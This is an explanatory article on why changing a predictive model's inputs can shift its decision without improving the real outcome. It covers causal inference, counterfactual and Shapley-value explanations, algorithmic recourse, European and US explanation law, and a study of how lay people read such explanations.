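# When changing a model's prediction does not change the outcome: recourse, causation and AI advice

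## What is the difference between moving a prediction and changing an outcome?

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past records. It takes facts about a case, called inputs, and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient will fall ill again. Lenders, employers and hospitals use such models to make decisions about people. Changing an input to get a more favorable estimate sometimes improves the outcome too, but often it does not, so a model can be a poor source of advice on what to change. Causal inference, the study of what data can reveal about the effects of actions, explains why.

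Suppose a hospital wants to keep out visitors who have Covid, and some of them have no recent test. A model estimates from their symptoms and vaccination status whether they are infected. The hospital turns away a man with a cough, who takes some cough drops, returns without the cough and is admitted. The cough drops changed the model's estimate but did nothing to the infection. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use this case to motivate a method for giving advice that must improve the person's real situation. In their simulated population, half the visitors are vaccinated, 91% of the vaccinated are free of infection compared with 9% of the unvaccinated, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to 2,000 such visitors admitted everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not. The easiest way for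 a rejected visitor to get in was therefore to suppress the symptoms, which made nobody less infected. The model had been right about roughly 95% of these rejected visitors, but after they suppressed their symptoms it was right only about the 5% it had wrongly turned away the first time.

The outcome, written Y, is the real-world state that a model's builders train it to predict, here infection. The prediction is the model's output for a given set of inputs. Input sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In the hospital example, input sensitivity is large for the symptom, but the symptom has no effect on infection. Vaccination never changes the model's decision, yet in this population it raises the chance of being free of infection from 9% to 91%.

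### Seeing, doing and imagining

To work out what an action does, we need a description of how the facts come about. A structural causal model describes this with a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation determines its variable from the variable's direct causes and unobserved noise, which stands for everything the equations leave out. In the hospital example, infection depends on vaccination and chance, and symptoms depend on infection and chance. A causal graph omits the equations and shows only an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, in this case vaccination → infection → symptoms.

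These equations have a direction that ordinary statistical formulas lack. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a student whose grade depends on the hours she studied. A teacher who knows only the grades can estimate the hours quite well by fitting the formula backwards. But adding points to a student's grade would not change how long she had studied.

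With such a model, we can separate three questions that we mix up in everyday language. The simplest is which things occur together. This is written P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have the value x. For example, 95% of the hospital's visitors without symptoms are free of infection. Ordinary machine learning answers questions of this kind.

To predict the effect of an action, we instead need P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y after an intervention sets X to x. We compute this by replacing the equation that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. If the hospital gave every visitor effective cough drops, symptoms would no longer depend on infection, and the share free of infection would remain 50%.

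The last question is what would have happened to a particular person had something been done differently. The answer is called a structural counterfactual, and computing it takes three steps. Abduction infers the person's noise terms from what is known about them. Action replaces the equation of the variable that changes. Prediction then computes the outcome from the altered equations and the person's own noise terms. If the hospital knows only that a visitor coughs, abduction puts the chance that he is free of infection at 5%, and silencing the cough leaves it at 5%. The chance that a visitor without a cough is free of infection is therefore 95%, 50% or 5%, depending on which question one asks.

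The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in a hierarchy, often called the ladder of causation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug for which the answers conflict. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. If doctors gave it to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. In the records, however, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones, which looks like strong evidence for the drug. This happens because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show.

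Resistance is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. It makes patients more likely to get the drug, through its effect on the symptom, and also more likely to survive. The drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about 90% of the untreated patients who survived. The doctors were choosing well which patients to treat, and the survival figures reflect those choices more than the drug's effect.

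Bareinboim and colleagues prove that collecting more records cannot settle the matter. For any structural causal model, there is another that would produce exactly the same records but give different answers about actions. Suppose the records show that half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover. The treatment may do nothing, but the records fit equally well with a world in which treating everyone would raise recovery to three quarters, because the patients who would benefit are the ones who do not get it.

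A randomised trial would tell those two worlds apart, but it usually can't show what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. If half the patients recover in both arms of a trial, the treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took it and died would have died anyway if the treatment has no effect, but would have lived without it if the treatment kills half the patients. A trial can settle such questions in some cases, for instance when the treatment fully determines the outcome, with no noise, but a structural causal model drawn at random has probability zero of being one of these cases.

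Moving between the levels requires extra knowledge, usually in the form of a causal graph. Identifying a causal effect means showing that it can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) stress in *Causal Machine Learning* that no amount of data will isolate an effect that is not identified.

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on a huge number of simulated tables with known true effects, so that it can estimate from a new table of observational data how changing each input would change the outcome. On fresh simulated tables with linear equations, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95, falling to 0.74 when the simulation included hidden confounders. This is impressive, but it does not get around the theorem. When several causal models fit a table equally well, the network's best possible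 answer is an average over them, weighted by how often each kind appeared in the simulations, so its estimates still depend on the assumptions built into its training data.

### A worked example

A small model with three variables shows how far input sensitivity can stray from the effect of an action. Let C be a cause of Y, and let Y be a cause of E:

Y = C + noise
E = Y + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, C could be practice, Y skill and E a test score, all measured from a baseline of zero. A college wants skilled applicants but can see only practice and test scores.

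C and E each differ from Y by a standard normal error. Because the two errors are independent and equally large, (C + E)/2 predicts Y with a smaller average squared error than any other rule based on C and E. The variance of its error is 1/2, half of what C alone would give. The college accepts anyone whose prediction is 0 or above.

An applicant with C = −1 and E = −1 gets a prediction of −1, and the college rejects them. Both inputs have a sensitivity of 1/2, so raising either E or C by 2 would bring the prediction to 0.

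The applicant could set E to 1 by getting hold of the test questions. This intervention, do(E = 1), replaces the equation for E but leaves the equation for Y unchanged. The prediction becomes (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 and the college accepts, but the applicant's expected skill is still −1. König and colleagues call this gaming, an action that wins acceptance without improving the outcome.

For C, the formula makes the opposite error and overstates the change needed. It gives an increase of 2 because it holds E at −1 while C changes, but E depends on C through Y. Abduction gives the sum of the applicant's two noises as E − C, which is 0 here. These noises stay fixed, so raising C by 1, to 0, raises Y by 1, and E rises with Y to 0. The prediction is then (0 + 0)/2 = 0, and the college accepts the applicant after half the increase that the formula gives.

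| What happens to the applicant | C | E | Prediction | Expected Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| E raised by 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C raised by 2, E forcibly held at −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C raised by 1, E free to follow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula's figure of 2 corresponds to the third row, which describes an unusual applicant who practises a great deal and becomes skilled but somehow keeps the old test score. Per unit of change, the true effect on Y is 1 for C and 0 for E, while the formula assigns 1/2 to both. It therefore understates the effect of C and overstates the effect of E, although it is the best available predictor.

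*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two questions a rejected applicant might ask: what profile would have led to acceptance, and what actions would have led to that profile. The model's formula is enough to answer the first question, but answering the second requires the causal equations behind the model's inputs. The same confusion can arise with charts. Analysts often plot how a model's output responds as one input varies while the rest keep their recorded values. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that such a plot shows a direct effect on the model's output and omits any effect the change would have through the other inputs.

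A second applicant shows how an individual effect can differ from a general one. This applicant has practised little (C = −2) but has a test score of E = 0, so the prediction is again −1. The score is better than so little practice would suggest, so abduction gives an expected noise of +1 in this applicant's Y, perhaps reflecting some talent. If the college could set everyone's C to −1, Y would average −1 across the population, but this applicant's expected Y would be 0.

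### Where the gap comes from

Effects used as inputs, such as the cough and the test score, are the most obvious source of this difference. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The gauge shows the pressure in the boiler, but forcing its needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. Effects are excellent inputs for prediction, often better than causes, because they reflect what has already happened.

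Confounders cause problems when they are missing from the model's inputs. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well. Even if all the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones will be associated with worse health afterwards. This false signal disappears if the model is given a full account of how ill each patient was beforehand. Flaxman and colleagues built a small example in which an input had no effect on the outcome but shared a cause with it. They measured how much a model relied on each input with SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The confounded input received almost no credit, because the common cause was also an input. When the common cause is missing, a model that ignored the association would predict less accurately, because the association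 holds in its data.

Selection is harder to spot because the records can look normal. Suppose a lender made loans only to people with a high income or a rich guarantor, so it has repayment records only for them. Every low earner in those records has a rich guarantor, and most of these low earners repay. If the guarantor is not among the inputs, the model will underestimate how much income matters. Receiving a loan is a common effect of income and guarantor, called a collider. Looking only at cases where a collider takes a certain value can create an association between its causes that does not exist in the wider population. Zhao and Hastie show that the same thing can happen when a collider is one of the inputs, so adding variables to a model can make its causal interpretation less accurate.

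Even a model with none of these faults can mislead if its inputs are correlated. In one of Flaxman and colleagues' test cases, a first variable affects the outcome only through a second. SHAP assigns the first variable very little importance because the model doesn't need it when it has the second, yet changing the first would change the outcome a great deal. Someone choosing what to change from the top of an importance ranking would overlook it. Changing one input while holding the others fixed may also describe a person who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience. The model's output for such a person is a guess because the records contain nobody like that.

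Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, give much the same list of reasons an input can predict well without being worth changing: it may be a proxy, a confounder, a consequence of something else or a sign of who gets treated.

### When sensitivity and effect agree

Sometimes a prediction's sensitivity to an input matches the effect that changing the input would have on the outcome. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the partial dependence plot, a common way of summarising this sensitivity, has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard method for computing causal effects. The plot is computed by setting one input to a chosen value in every record, leaving the other inputs as they are, and averaging the model's predictions. Back-door adjustment averages the outcome over the other variables in the same way. If the model estimates the average outcome well, the two agree whenever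 the other inputs meet the back-door criterion.

The first requirement is that no other input is a direct or indirect effect of the one that changes. The second is that the other inputs block every back-door path, meaning every route in the causal graph that starts with an arrow pointing into the changed input and ends at the outcome. Roughly, the inputs must account for all the common causes and must not include a collider that opens a new route. Both requirements concern the causal graph, so a model's accuracy on held-out data can't show whether they hold.

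A model's sensitivity to an input can differ from the full effect of changing that input, even when every input is a cause of the outcome. If the inputs are exactly the outcome's direct causes and there are no hidden confounders, Bareinboim and colleagues' conditions imply that setting all of them at once has the effect the model predicts. But changing only one input may change others, which also affect the outcome. The sensitivity then gives the input's direct effect and leaves out its effect through the other inputs.

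The college's formula fails the first part of the criterion because E is a remote effect of C. Without E as an input, the best prediction of Y is C. This prediction's sensitivity to C is 1, which is also the true effect of C on Y, so the applicant at C = −1 learns correctly that raising C by 1 is enough. However, the variance of the prediction error doubles, from 1/2 to 1. A college that cares only about choosing well among applicants who do not react to its rule should keep E. If it also wants to tell applicants what to work on, it needs the formula without E or the causal equations.

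With real data, researchers have to justify the causal graph they assume. Zhao and Hastie used records of 506 areas around Boston to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assumed that pollution causes none of the other recorded variables, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those variables block every back-door path. Partial dependence plots from three machine-learning models then suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie call their assumptions subjective judgments and leave open whether pollution or an unrecorded confounder causes the drop.

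## What do explanations of a model's decision tell the person it concerns?

People refused a loan or a job because of a model's score rarely see the model, let alone a causal graph of its inputs. If they receive anything beyond the refusal, it is usually an explanation that the lender or employer computed from the model. Some explanation methods find the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision, or the easiest such change for the person to make. Others divide the score among the inputs. In their standard forms, these methods all describe how the model's output depends on its inputs, without using knowledge of what causes the outcome the model predicts.

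### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to make a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations because a modern model can contain millions of internal values, and a list of them would mean nothing to the applicant.

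Finding a counterfactual explanation resembles training the model in reverse. During training, a computer holds the records fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until the predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the person's inputs. Let x be the person's real inputs, x′ the altered ones, f the model and t the score that would bring acceptance. The computer looks for the x′ that minimises

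λ · (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises any gap between the new score and the target t, and the second is the distance between the real and the altered profile. λ sets the weight of the first term. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to t. It also starts from several random profiles, because a single search can stop at an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

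Income in pounds and employment in years need a common scale before anyone can add them up. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of input k from its median in the data. A change then counts for less in an input that varies a lot between people. Summing absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to confine the change to one or two inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

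They tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they searched for inputs that would give an average predicted grade. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, it left earlier grades unchanged. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for both Black students it raised the exam score and changed their race to white. The change of race is absurd as advice, but it is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on race.

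A counterfactual explanation requires only the model, so it differs from a structural counterfactual, which requires causal equations. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent, and they argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. In a second test, on diabetes risk, one explanation was that a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a medical test had been 154.3. The calculation does not show whether a treatment that brought her insulin to that level would change her chance of diabetes.

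The college from the previous section shows how the method can pick the wrong input. Its formula was (C + E)/2, and the rejected applicant had practice C = −1 and a test score E = −1. Suppose that practice is normally distributed with variance 1. Test scores then have variance 3, because they contain all the variation in practice plus two further sources of noise. The applicant needs C + E to rise by 2, and an increase of 2 counts as a distance of 1.7 in the test score but 3.0 in practice. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that a test score of 1 would have led to acceptance. This is true of the model, but as advice it encourages gaming. The method picks the test score because scores vary more than practice, and in a chain like this one an effect always varies more than its cause.

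An applicant may also mistake one possible change for the only one. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods produce changes that are sufficient, rather than necessary, for a different decision. Some newer methods give ranges instead of single values, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. In an experiment with 252 people, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues found that ranges were easier to understand (*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*).

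### Changes that a person can make

Nobody can act on an explanation that requires them to be younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to inputs that a person can alter. They call the ability to reverse a decision in this way recourse. For a person with inputs x, their method finds the list of changes a that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = accept and a ∈ A(x)

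Here A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. It excludes changes to age, allows someone to gain a doctorate but not lose one, and requires a whole number of credit cards. If the model is a weighted sum of inputs with a cut-off, standard software takes under a tenth of a second to find the easiest change that flips the prediction or prove that none exists. The proof is useful to anyone checking a model, because a search can fail to find a change that does exist.

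Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means every way of reversing the decision involves moving at least one input by 25 percentiles or more. They used this measure to audit models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Making the models simpler hardly affected their accuracy, but it nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no recourse. The cause was an input recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which no future behaviour can change. Ustun and colleagues suggest that a lender could record recent defaults instead.

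Another test compared a model trained on people of all ages with one trained without anyone under 35. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy could miss this difference.

However, a feasible change can still be bad advice. For a 28-year-old whom the all-ages model rejects, the list of changes that would help includes having one payment 60 to 89 days overdue instead of none. This counts as feasible because a borrower could pay a bill two months late. Late payments can raise the score from a weighted sum when several of its inputs measure nearly the same thing, because the weight on each input depends on the others.

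The expression x + a also assumes that changing the chosen inputs leaves the others unchanged. Ustun and colleagues warn that reversing a decision can harm a borrower who remains unable to repay, and they suggest screening proposed changes by their estimated effect on repayment.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Many explanations rank the model's inputs and give a number for how much each one raised or lowered the prediction. The SHAP method computes these numbers as Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for the person and its average prediction.

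The calculation starts with no knowledge of the person and reveals the inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known. Because this depends on what is already known, the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs revealed before input i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The values φᵢ add up to the difference between the model's actual prediction and its expected prediction when no inputs are known.

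Computing v(S) requires filling in the inputs that are still unknown. The conditional version averages the model's output over people who share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The interventional version keeps the known values but draws the others from the whole population, as if they were unrelated to the known ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example in which this choice strongly affects the result. A model has two inputs but uses only the first, so f = X₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a person with X₁ = X₂ = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the two inputs share credit for a difference of 1/2. In the conditional version, learning X₂ first also reveals X₁ and raises the expected prediction by 1/2, while learning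 X₂ second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, X₂ gets 1/4, half of the credit, although the model ignores it. In the interventional version X₂ gets nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give the same result only when the inputs are independent.

The word "interventional" is misleading for anyone who wants advice. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers that go into the algorithm, and the intervention changes only the numbers, as if a clerk typed a higher income into the application form while the applicant went on earning the same. These inputs cause the output regardless of what causes what outside the computer, so anyone can compute these values without a causal graph of the world. For the same reason, the values cannot show what would happen if the applicant really earned more.

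*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a further version that does use a causal graph of the inputs. When it sets one input, the inputs that depend on it change too. For the college's rejected applicant, whose prediction is −1 against an average of 0, the three versions give different answers:

| Where the unknown input comes from | Credit to practice (C) | Credit to test score (E) |
|---|---|---|
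| The whole population (interventional) | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| People with the same known value (conditional) | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| The causal equations (causal) | −3/4 | −1/4 |

In the conditional version, the expected prediction is −1 if we know only that C = −1, because someone with that little practice also has an expected test score of −1. If we know only that E = −1, the expected prediction is −2/3. Averaging over the two orders gives the second row. The causal version gives practice more of the credit, since setting the test score leaves practice unchanged. It still gives the test score some credit, because the score affects the prediction even though it doesn't affect skill.

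Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from an online lender, ranked each applicant's inputs by their Shapley values, and then reset the inputs to the average one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one gave credit to inputs the model did not use. Chen and colleagues conclude that applicants who want a loan should get the interventional version. However, they measured success by the model's own prediction, so the experiment shows how to lower an applicant's predicted risk but not whether the applicant would repay.

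A second experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The fitted model tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the true causes, because it also assigned importance to genes the model did not use. Such a ranking can help a biologist choose which genes to test in the laboratory, but it cannot replace the tests, because it also assigns importance to genes that merely vary along with a true cause.

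*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a technical drawback of each version. The conditional version needs a separate model of how the inputs relate to each other, while the interventional version runs the original model on unrealistic combinations of inputs.

Shapley values can be a poor guide even to the model's own behaviour, because they compare a person with the average rather than show what a small change would do. If a model has only one input, that input's Shapley value is the person's prediction minus the average prediction, whether the prediction rises or falls as the input increases from its present value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result for SHAP and a related method called Integrated Gradients. If the model can be moderately complex, then without strong further assumptions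 nobody can conclude that users of these methods do better than random guessing at working out how the prediction would respond to a change, or at finding recourse.

Other ways of scoring inputs have a different problem. Suppose a model accepts people with a low or a high value of some input and rejects those in between. Rejected people near the lower end of that range should reduce the value, and those near the upper end should increase it. If similar people are to receive similar explanations, the recommended change must be zero somewhere in the middle, so a person there is given no direction even though either one could lead to acceptance. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that every method of this kind has this problem for at least one model.

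### Finding errors, auditing and contesting

None of this makes the explanations useless. For some purposes, the right thing to know is how the model responds to its inputs.

Correcting a mistake in a record is the clearest case. Suppose a credit file contains a late payment that belongs to somebody else. Removing it changes one input and nothing else, so the new prediction is exactly what the model gives when that input changes and the others stay fixed. The applicant's ability to repay stays the same, but the prediction now uses correct information. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they defended treating inputs as independent, since errors in different parts of a record are often largely unrelated.

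Auditors also want to know about the model itself. A counterfactual explanation reveals that the law school network depends on race, and it requires no theory of why students do well. Conditional Shapley values can help when a lender has removed a sensitive input but the model reconstructs it from others. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records of 25,535 Americans. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional Shapley values still gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs the model used. An auditor could look for traces of race or sex in the same way.

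A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what counted against them, including what they cannot change. This conflicts with the aim of telling people what they can do. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that an explanation built around the easiest changes may hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race. A rejected applicant might conclude that their savings were the problem and never think of complaining. An organisation that sends only feasible changes withholds some of the best evidence of discrimination.

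Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation. They recommend SHAP for explaining what a model is doing and diagnosing problems with it, but warn against using it to decide what to change to get a better outcome.

### When a change of input is not an action

Barocas and colleagues examine what has to be true for an explanation to work as advice. Their most important point is that an explanation describes changes in a model's inputs without specifying which actions would produce them. Someone told to increase their income could ask for a raise, work longer hours or find another job, and each of these may affect other inputs too.

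They consider an applicant who could get a loan either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. Suppose the lender's formula treats these as equivalent, and the applicant has been in the job for two years. Taking a new job that pays $8,000 more would leave the applicant further from the loan, because it resets the length of employment to zero, which counts as much as losing $20,000 of income. An applicant who stays in the current job and gets a $2,500 raise after three months would qualify with half the increase given in the explanation.

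An applicant who is told only about income cannot foresee this, because short explanations list what should change but omit what must stay the same. Ustun and colleagues recognise the same weakness in their lists, and suggest adding the inputs that a person should leave unchanged or recommending changes that go somewhat beyond the minimum needed.

The distance between profiles is another weak point. In one lender's data, a year of employment might count the same as $5,000 of income, and in another's, the same as $10,000, so the same person could receive different explanations from the two lenders for reasons unrelated to them. Applicants care about the money, time or effort a change would take, which varies from person to person and depends on the rest of their lives. For example, someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job would be unwise to stay in the old one just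 to improve their credit score.

Barocas and colleagues also question whether the model will behave as the applicant expects. Lenders retrain their models, so the requirements may change before the applicant meets them. Exceeding a requirement may also hurt the applicant, since a model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Loans also come at different interest rates, so someone who would accept only a cheap loan learns little from an explanation of how to get an expensive one. The lender can choose whichever explanation best serves its profits.

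Some of these problems have practical remedies. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. A lender could also ask applicants which changes they would find easiest. But a promise guarantees only the decision, so an applicant who games the score may get a loan they are no better able to repay. According to Barocas and colleagues, preventing gaming and accounting for the links between inputs requires a model built on the causes of the outcome, which a lender cannot obtain just by describing its existing model more fully.

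### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States give people rights to explanations of automated decisions. These laws differ in how much detail they require and which decisions they cover, and they rarely distinguish an accurate explanation of a decision from advice on how to get a better decision.

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK learned little more than that the agency had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

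An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman concerned should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company that regards the details as trade secrets must give them to the authority or court handling the case, which then decides how much the person may see.

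Under the judgment, the national court in a case like CK's could also find it sufficient to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, partly because they argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court has now recognised that right and treated something like their proposal as one acceptable way of meeting it.

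However, the Court is describing input sensitivity, and the test is whether the statement is true of the agency's scoring. The factors the Vienna expert mentioned include date of birth, sex and address. Telling CK that she would have passed if she had been older could be accurate, intelligible and useful in a complaint, though she could not change her age. The Court says that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their views on a decision and contest it. The judgment does not require the company to check whether acting on the information would improve anyone's finances, or even lead to acceptance next time.

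Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of a decision that significantly affects them, if the organisation based it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. This right can cover decisions in which a person takes the final step, whereas the GDPR provision in CK's case concerns fully automated ones. But both are rights to an account of what happened, so a bank could comply with Article 86 without telling the applicant how to do better.

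It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amended Article 113 postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and access to essential services, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in the part of the Act on remedies, separate from the obligations on high-risk systems, so a rejected applicant could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. A bank could reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the rules for such systems do not apply yet.

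American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice with its specific reasons, in practice usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues quote the act's legislative history, which expresses the hope that applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". But the regulation requires only that the reasons be the actual ones. According to its official interpretation, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so the notice need not indicate which direction of change would help.

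The official interpretation suggests that a lender can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. If the score is a simple sum of points, the shortfall from the average of all applicants equals the interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed. In the college example, practice and the test score would tie as reasons for the refusal, although only practice affects skill. A notice could therefore comply with the regulation and still lead the applicant to work on the test score without improving the skill.

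The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees these rules, issued two circulars on how they apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) concluded that such lenders could not tick reasons on the agency's sample form that did not accurately reflect why they had refused someone. The CFPB has since withdrawn both. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and a list published by the news site PYMNTS, in *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, includes the 2023 one. This removed the agency's interpretation of the law but did not repeal the act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give the actual reasons for a refusal. They have no duty to find out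 whether acting on those reasons will make an applicant more likely to repay.

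## Do people read explanations of a model as advice about the world?

The law lets lenders describe how a model reached its decision without checking what would happen if the applicant acted on that description. This matters if people take such explanations as more than facts about the model. In everyday speech, a sentence of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened" usually implies that A is a cause of B. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, give the example of a runner who sprains her ankle, takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of an alternative without side effects than if the alternative would also have tired her.

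A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision has the same form. Tešić and Hahn ran two experiments to test whether such explanations lead people to believe that the model's inputs cause the outcome.

### Advice for a friend who wants a higher salary

In the first experiment, 93 adults in the UK and Ireland imagined that their friend Tom had asked them how to increase his salary. They considered nine factors. Two of them, an advanced degree and the choice between the private and public sectors, plausibly affect pay. Owning a smart watch or an office plant seems irrelevant. Expensive clothes and a penthouse apartment are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause it. The other three factors were sleep, expensive haircuts and frequent skiing.

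Tešić and Hahn randomly divided the participants into three groups. The 30 people in the control group read nothing about AI. Another 31 read that an AI system used these factors to predict salaries and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000, which was close to the UK median. The remaining 32 read the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, the AI would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

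Everyone then answered three questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For the Expectation question, they judged whether employees with, say, an advanced degree would also have a higher salary. For the Action question, they said whether they would recommend that Tom start such a degree in the hope of increasing his salary. Some Action questions specified that Tom had enough time and money, so that participants would not reject a degree only for lack of either. The third question was how confident they were in their Expectation answer.

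Expectation is about which things occur together, P(Y | X = x). Action is about what an intervention would achieve, P(Y | do(X = x)). A sensible person could give the penthouse 90 for Expectation and 5 for Action, because people in penthouses earn more but renting one won't get Tom a raise. If an explanation only convinces people that a factor is a good predictor, their Expectation answers should rise. If only their Action answers rise, they have probably come to see the factor as a cause.

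A loan applicant can have a good reason to act on an explanation that is true only of the lender's model, because the lender uses the model to decide who gets the money. The salary example also avoids this complication, since Tom's pay doesn't depend on the AI's prediction and he gains nothing by changing the prediction.

Learning the prediction alone raised people's Expectation answers compared with the control group (p = .03) but not their Action answers (p = .74). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups differed only by chance. People who also saw the explanations gave higher Action answers than both other groups (p < .001 in each comparison), but their Expectation answers were not significantly higher than those of people who saw only the prediction (p = .36). The explanations made people more willing to recommend a change, apparently without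 making them think the factor was a better predictor. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small rise in Expectation.

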